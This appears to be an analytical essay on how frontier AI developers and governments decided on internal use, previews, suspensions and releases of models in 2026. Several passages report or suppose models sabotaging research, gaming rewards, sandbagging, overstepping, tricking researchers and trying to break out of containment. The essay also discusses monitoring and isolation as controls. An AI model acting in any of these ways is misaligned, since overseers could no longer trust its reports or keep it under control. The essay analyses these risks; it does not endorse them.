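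Internal deployment also carries a risk that general release mostly does not. Employees use these models to build the next ones, so a model could corrupt research that later decisions rely on. A model working on a subscriber's online shop has little opportunity to do this. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released with a High rating in self-improvement, and the system card discusses this risk. Such a model might, for example, alter the results of a safety test or give researchers a misleading account of an experiment. Its contribution could look like ordinary work and do no immediate harm, but the error might carry over into later models.

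Even so, OpenAI appears to hold internal use to a lower standard of conduct. AFP quotes Jain as saying that the company wants its development to be safe wherever a model is used, but has "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. A reasonable argument for the difference is that inside the company, OpenAI can isolate a model, watch everything it does and switch it off without disappointing a customer. The strength of that argument depends on how well the isolation and monitoring work.

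### The employees' warning

In November, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies' unreleased models could be released safely, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). The article drew on more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the internal debates, who said these models were far more powerful than the public ones. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, but others were not convinced and wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

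They argue that trial-and-error training rewards a model for passing tests, and that a more capable model is better at getting the reward in unintended ways, including by breaking safety rules. Researchers have relied on a model's written reasoning to notice this, but according to the sources, the most advanced models reveal less of what they are doing. One researcher said that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully." If that is right, tests become less reliable as models become more capable and more in need of testing.

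OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company's responsibility began in training and included its own use of its models. The spokesperson said Anthropic might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and pointed to a recent delay in training a model.

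The warning is hard to weigh. Its sources are unnamed, and two dozen people may not represent the staff of two large companies. But the sources know about models that outsiders cannot examine, and in the replies Mills reports, neither company claims that its strongest model is ready for release. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made a milder version of the point in September, telling reporters that "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment."

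Anthropic's reply is also right, as the break-in at Hugging Face shows, but it only rebuts the view that keeping the strongest models for internal use solves the problem. It doesn't address doubts about whether anyone should be training them, and it isn't an argument for release. Keeping a model internal does prevent outsiders from misusing it, unless they steal it, and reduces the number of tasks in which the model could overstep. But the remaining tasks involve some of the company's most sensitive systems, and fewer outsiders can notice when something goes wrong.

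Mills describes a compromise that some people favour, in which companies keep their strongest models in-house and outsiders benefit through products for business, science or mathematics. Claude Security already works a little like this, since its customers receive only findings. Such products would make misuse harder, but the model would still be doing the work, so it would have to behave well enough to do it.

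### Safety cases before release

If a model can do serious harm before release, the developer also needs an argument for its safety before then. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases and requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

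While the case for opening Fable 5 rested on safeguards against users, a safety case for a training run has to show that the run will not cause serious harm even if the model behaves badly. The developer could divide that claim into four parts:

- The model cannot reach outside systems from the training environment.
- Monitoring would detect an attempt to do so.
- Staff, or an automatic system, could stop the run before the attempt did serious damage.
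- The evidence so far suggests that the model's conduct is not getting worse as its abilities grow.

OpenAI's measures address most of these. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, inside several layers of isolation, and monitors most uses of them. Bloomberg (2026) reports that the company resumed training its most capable systems only after cutting off their internet access. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the research environment, so it can fix weaknesses before a model exploits them unprompted.

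Such containment tests partly avoid the problem of suspicion. In a test of conduct, the developer wants to know what the model would choose to do, and a model that recognises the test may choose differently. In a containment test, the developer tells the model to break out and sees whether it can, so its normal inclinations matter less as long as it really tries. The developer can't assume that it is trying, given how well GPT-6 Astra hid its sandbagging when OpenAI told it to. The developer also has to repeat the tests as models improve, because containment that held against this year's strongest model may not hold against the one now in training.

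Unlike a decision made only at release, this approach covers the months in which the break-in at Hugging Face happened. It could also catch bad habits while they are easier to correct. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra only after it had a model to test for an October launch. If reviewers had required evidence about overstepping at several points during training, they might have noticed the problem earlier and changed what the training rewarded. The company would also have been under less pressure to find the evidence good enough. Stopping a run after a week wastes a week of computing, while refusing to release a finished model also means giving up expected sales.

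There are reasons to doubt how much such a case can establish. A half-trained model's good behaviour is weak evidence about the finished one, especially if its abilities improve suddenly. The evidence of alignment also comes from the kinds of tests that models increasingly recognise. OpenAI says that for this reason it relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, and gives alignment more weight as a model gains wider access. This seems sensible for research, but it means the least certain evidence matters most when a model reaches Codex, where it may work on a user's own computer with their files and passwords.

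## Who decides on wider access, and on what grounds

Developers have made most decisions about wider access by reviewing their own models and deciding for themselves whether the evidence is good enough. But the US government intervened twice in June 2026. It ordered the suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and two weeks later it asked OpenAI to start with a limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol.

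| Model | Restricted from (2026) | Wider access | Stated reason for the limit | Stated condition for opening | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, then Fable 5 | 7 April | 9 June, as Fable 5 | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | Safeguards that block the most dangerous outputs | Anthropic |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, suspended | 12 June | 1 July for Fable 5; later, a set of US organisations for Mythos 5 | A reported way around Fable 5's safeguards | Unclear; Anthropic first repaired the safeguards | The US government |
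| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June | 9 July | A request from the Trump administration | Unclear | OpenAI, at the government's request |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | The following days | Hacking ability that OpenAI rated Critical | Safeguards against exploit development and the model's own harmful actions | OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | 13 October | More testing before a wider release | Unclear | Google |

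The public waited 63 days between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5, but 13 days for GPT-5.6 Sol and for Argon, and a few days for Astra. Anthropic wrote as late as 2 June that the safeguards it needed did not exist yet. By September, customers could buy Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so withholding another model of similar strength protected the public less and lost its developer more business. The dates alone don't show whether better safeguards or stronger competition did more to shorten the wait.

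Thirteen days is also too short for much of a head start, since maintainers need about two weeks to fix one serious flaw. The limited periods for GPT-5.6 Sol and Argon make more sense as a last round of testing.

Even the conditions that companies have stated are loose. In April, Anthropic did not say how often its safeguards had to block dangerous outputs or how long they had to withstand an attack. So nobody outside the company could have worked out on 8 June that Fable 5 would meet the condition the next day.

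### Gemini 4 Argon in Google's coding tools

Google announced Argon on 30 September, but Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* reports that at first only testers, trusted partners and government users had access. They belonged to Google's Fairwind Program. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* reports that the program serves governments and partners that need Google's most advanced cybersecurity models.

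Argon reached Google's coding products on 13 October. *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon* (Financial Express, 2026) lists the coding assistant Antigravity, its command-line version, and Android Studio Canary, a test version of Google's program for writing Android apps. Subscribers need the Ultra plan, which costs at least $100 a month in the US, to use Argon in Antigravity. Those on the $20 Pro plan can use it in the Gemini app and in search, and free users cannot use it.

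The Ultra requirement is a price limit more than a safety limit, because any developer who pays by usage can get Argon through Google's API and connect it to another coding tool. Google did keep one safety restriction. The News International's *Google’s flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here* reports that vetted defenders in the Fairwind Program get a version with specialised cybersecurity abilities, and that Google planned to admit hundreds of new participants. Google's division is therefore much like Anthropic's, with one version for programmers and another for vetted security specialists.

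Google told customers that it had evaluated Argon for malicious use, misalignment and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads. Customers can't tell from this list which result would have made Google wait longer.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5, the strongest model on the market, had been public for three days when the government acted on a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards. The government took the model away from users within a day. Two days before the government acted, according to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had complained in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that policy was moving very slowly.

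It did so with an export control directive. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main US law on exports of dual-use technology, the Commerce Department can require a licence before someone sends controlled goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export. A company that sells subscriptions online often can't tell which of its users are foreign nationals, so an export control can easily close a hosted model to everyone.

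Export law suits an emergency because the government can act without waiting for Congress to pass an AI law, but it is much less suited to explaining a decision. The 2018 Act exempts most decisions made under it from the usual public comment rules and much of the usual court review. If the directive rested on that Act, Anthropic had few ways to contest it quickly. Anthropic also said that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, which makes it harder for other developers to learn what to avoid.

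Fable 5 returned on 1 July after 19 days offline, once Anthropic had repaired its safeguards and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested them. Mythos 5 returned only to a set of US organisations that the government had approved.

The reported weakness was in Fable 5's safeguards, but the directive also covered Mythos 5, whose users were already allowed to do much of the work those safeguards block. The suspension therefore took a tool away from defenders because of a fault in a version they were not using. The government may have worried about the underlying model, which the two versions share, or about some of the organisations that had access. Without a published explanation, outsiders cannot tell whether a narrower order would have been enough.

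### Taking back a model that people use

The suspension probably did less damage than a later one would have. Few customers could have built much on Fable 5 in three days, and the directive did not cover Opus 4.8, so programmers could return to the model they had used the week before.

After six months with a newer model, a software company might have an assistant working overnight on tasks that only that model completes reliably. If the company lost access, it would have to retest its instructions on an older model and give some of the tasks back to people. Evidence that the newer model is dangerous may also take months to appear, so a government that waits for strong evidence may have to act when a suspension hurts customers most.

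Developers can reduce this disruption in advance by keeping the previous model running, telling customers what would lead to a suspension, and letting them practise switching. Fallback already helps a little, because anyone who uses Fable for sensitive work sometimes gets an answer from Opus instead and has to be able to work with that answer.

Long suspensions could also discourage people from reporting weaknesses. If a company expects a report to take its best product offline for 19 days, it may be less willing to invite outside testers. Anthropic's proposed scale for grading jailbreaks could help, provided the government agreed to suspend a model only for the most severe grades and accept a narrower repair for the others.

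### The preview of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's case was less disruptive. At the Trump administration's request, the company began with a limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June and released the model to the public on 9 July. Customers waited 13 days for a model they had never used, so nobody had to rebuild anything. If a review before release can find the same problems, it is much easier on customers than a suspension afterward. But a preview has fewer users, and some weaknesses may appear only when many people try to get around the safeguards.

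The request to OpenAI came 14 days after the directive against Anthropic, while Fable 5 was still offline. OpenAI may have been free to refuse, but it had just seen the government shut down a competitor's best model, so its agreement is weak evidence that it considered the preview necessary.

The timing also affected competition. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, eight days before the public could use GPT-5.6 Sol. Officials may not have considered this, but whoever controls release dates can give one company a week on sale without a comparable product from its main rival. A published rule, such as a fixed testing period for every model above a certain level of ability, would make favouritism easier to notice.

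### Binding powers and voluntary promises

Governments have several other ways to influence a release, but few of them allow an authority to forbid one.

| Instrument | Legal force | What an authority can require of a developer | What it can forbid |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Binding | A licence or approval before access resumes | Supplying controlled technology to foreign users, which can close a service to all |
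| US executive order on model review | Binding on federal agencies | Only what existing law supports | Only what existing law supports |
| White House accord of 29 September | Voluntary | Nothing | Nothing |
| EU AI Act | Binding for models on the EU market | Information, access for evaluation, measures to reduce risk | Making a model available in the EU |

The US president can use an executive order to direct federal agencies to test models and ask developers for early access, but an agency needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to stop a private company from releasing a model. An order on model review can therefore organise requests like the one to OpenAI without making them compulsory.

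The White House accord is a promise between the government and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The auditor might find that a company had ignored its own rules, but the accord gives nobody the legal power to stop the company from releasing a model.

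The EU AI Act goes much further. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer of such a model must test it, including by attacking it, reduce any serious risks found, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that doesn't comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

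Even so, developers do not need the Commission's approval before a release. The Act allows a suspension like Fable 5's, though with more procedure, but does not require a preview like GPT-5.6 Sol's. It also contains much less about models that developers keep for internal use, although some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened before release. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it does not let the state veto a release.

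A voluntary promise can also gain some legal force when the company that made it goes public. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary on Anthropic, points out that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since 19 November, so its statements to investors about its safety work now have consequences that a private company's blog post did not. This protects investors from false statements but does not stop the company from changing its mind.

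### Amodei's November essay

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published on 30 November, proposed a law that would take some of these decisions away from companies. The law would require risk assessments, independent testing, and evaluators who work inside a company with access like an employee's. It would also limit how fast companies may use AI to build better AI, and slow the most advanced development when safety falls behind. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, regulators could stop the training or deployment of a model that failed the safety requirements.

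Anthropic had recently promoted a weaker proposal. Tech Trenches describes a draft bill, leaked in October, under which only the Commerce Department could ask a court to halt a model. The department would have had to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The case against Fable 5 in June would probably have failed that test, because much weaker models could find the same flaws.

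The draft would also have overridden some state laws. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi judged the draft not clearly better than passing nothing. In the November essay, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed. That is a real change from the draft, but Tech Trenches notes that the speed limit he proposes has no bill text or sponsor yet.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had chosen to hold off on pretraining its next model. It had planned to begin in November but would now wait until January, a delay of six weeks or more. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

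*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes a second measure, which Amodei calls experimental. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Work on safety, security and alignment can start as soon as Anthropic approves the model for internal use. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days.

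The wait gives people some time to study a model before it helps build its successor. METR examined Anthropic's work from August to October and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times). It attributed around 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's own use of AI. If a company improves its models twice as fast, a six-week halt holds back as much progress as a 12-week halt did before. However, Business Today reports that Anthropic is continuing smaller research projects during its halt.

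### Whether Anthropic has paused general releases

News reports of the essay disagree about releases. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, treats the training delay as a pause in the release. Scripps News carried a CNN report that Anthropic "has paused the general release" of new advanced models. Business Today describes a separate decision to delay the general release of some frontier models until Anthropic is better at detecting and preventing misuse. Entrepreneur also reports, in *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*, that the company has postponed some launches.

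The essay's wording supports the narrower account. Amodei introduces Anthropic's measures by writing that "we have taken a number of actions", and Lotz lists the paused launches among practices the company had already adopted. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, so it cannot have stopped all general releases long before the essay. Most likely, Anthropic had already postponed the release of some models and was still holding them back on 30 November. The training delay is a separate measure that affects a model that does not exist yet.

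Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) had already reported on 14 August that Anthropic did not plan to release Model 2, an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos. It is unclear whether Model 2 is among the models Anthropic was holding back in November.

The hold makes it unlikely that Claude Code users will get a much stronger successor to Fable 5.2 until Anthropic's misuse detection improves. Anthropic could still update models that are already public. As in April, Anthropic has named the condition but given no figure that would let outsiders predict when it will be met.

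### Commercial motives

Companies lose money when they withhold a model. Scripps News quotes Amodei on "costly delays", and he has argued that six weeks matter because the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* adds that AI companies have a strong incentive to own the product people use, because customers then find it harder to leave. Coding assistants are one such product, so a company that keeps its best model out of its own assistant gives programmers a reason to try a competitor's.

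The companies compete hard for these customers. Google halved the price of Argon until 30 November, and Engadget reports that at this price Argon matched GPT-6 Astra on a general index of ability for 60% of the cost per task. At full price, Argon would cost about 20% more per task than Astra, so Google had good reason to attract programmers early. Google also reports that its own engineers' use of Argon raised code submissions by AI agents by more than 35% and cut the number of changes they had to undo by nearly a third. Such figures help Google sell the model and give programmers a reason not to wait for it.

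A company can also profit from saying that its model is too dangerous to sell. The warning suggests that the model is exceptionally powerful, and the restriction makes people want it. Tech Trenches lists Anthropic's and OpenAI's warnings since 2019 and argues that each one in 2026 came shortly before or after a product launch or a financing event. On 1 June, Anthropic filed confidentially for its stock market listing, and within days it called for a coordinated slowdown. The November essay came 11 days after the listing.

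The coincidence is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic released three pairs of Fable and Mythos models and several other models between June and November, so almost any statement it made would have been close to a launch. The critic also admits having no proof that anyone timed the warnings to match launches.

Anthropic's share price does not settle the matter either, though investors at least did not treat the delay as a disaster. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the essay. At a valuation of around $1.3 trillion, that is roughly $200 billion, far more than six weeks of sales. But Tech Trenches notes that the index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, which forces funds that follow those indexes to buy the shares.

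The history of the delay gives some support to both sides. Anthropic first disclosed it on 26 October, in the risk section of its prospectus, as a possible cause of lost revenue. A company inventing a delay for publicity would hardly have announced it that way. But Anthropic later presented the delay to the public as evidence of its high standards, so it did benefit from the publicity.

Amodei had defended Anthropic's record in October, after Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, accused the company of caring mainly about winning the race to superintelligence. Calvin pointed to its deals for $500 billion of computing power, its use of Claude to speed up AI research, and its abandoned pledge to pause. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's reply that Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months and turned away Chinese-controlled companies. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic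 CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), he counted the four months from February, when Anthropic had finished training a Mythos-class model, to June.

The restriction probably delayed wider access by less than four months. Anthropic would have needed some of that time to test any new model and prepare its launch, and it announced Mythos Preview only in April. Even the 63 days after the announcement could have cost it a great deal of revenue, although a shortage of computing capacity would have limited how much it could sell.

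thezvi accepts that several of Anthropic's decisions were costly and does not consider them schemes, but suspects that other pressures sometimes left the company little choice. This seems more plausible than either extreme. A company can believe that its model is dangerous, lose sales by withholding it, and still use the decision to impress customers and recruits.

Amodei's proposed law raises the same suspicion about rivals. If every leading US company had to wait 60 to 90 days, Anthropic could be more careful without falling behind them. Critics reply that large companies can afford testing, evaluators and delays much more easily than newcomers can. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video company Argil, who objects that Amodei says nothing about how to control the officials with the power to stop a model. The suspension of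 Fable 5, with its unexplained letter, makes that objection harder to dismiss. The objection supports published criteria and a right of appeal more than it supports leaving the decision to the companies.

Outsiders cannot check the delay. They never saw the original November schedule, and Anthropic alone decides when the security and alignment work is good enough to begin. They cannot check the 14-day wait either, because the company draws the line between safety research and capabilities research, and Tech Trenches found no promise to publish a log of how it uses a new model in those two weeks. Evaluators inside the company could check both if they were allowed to see the schedule and the records of computer use. thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access the companies promised, partly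 to protect their intellectual property.
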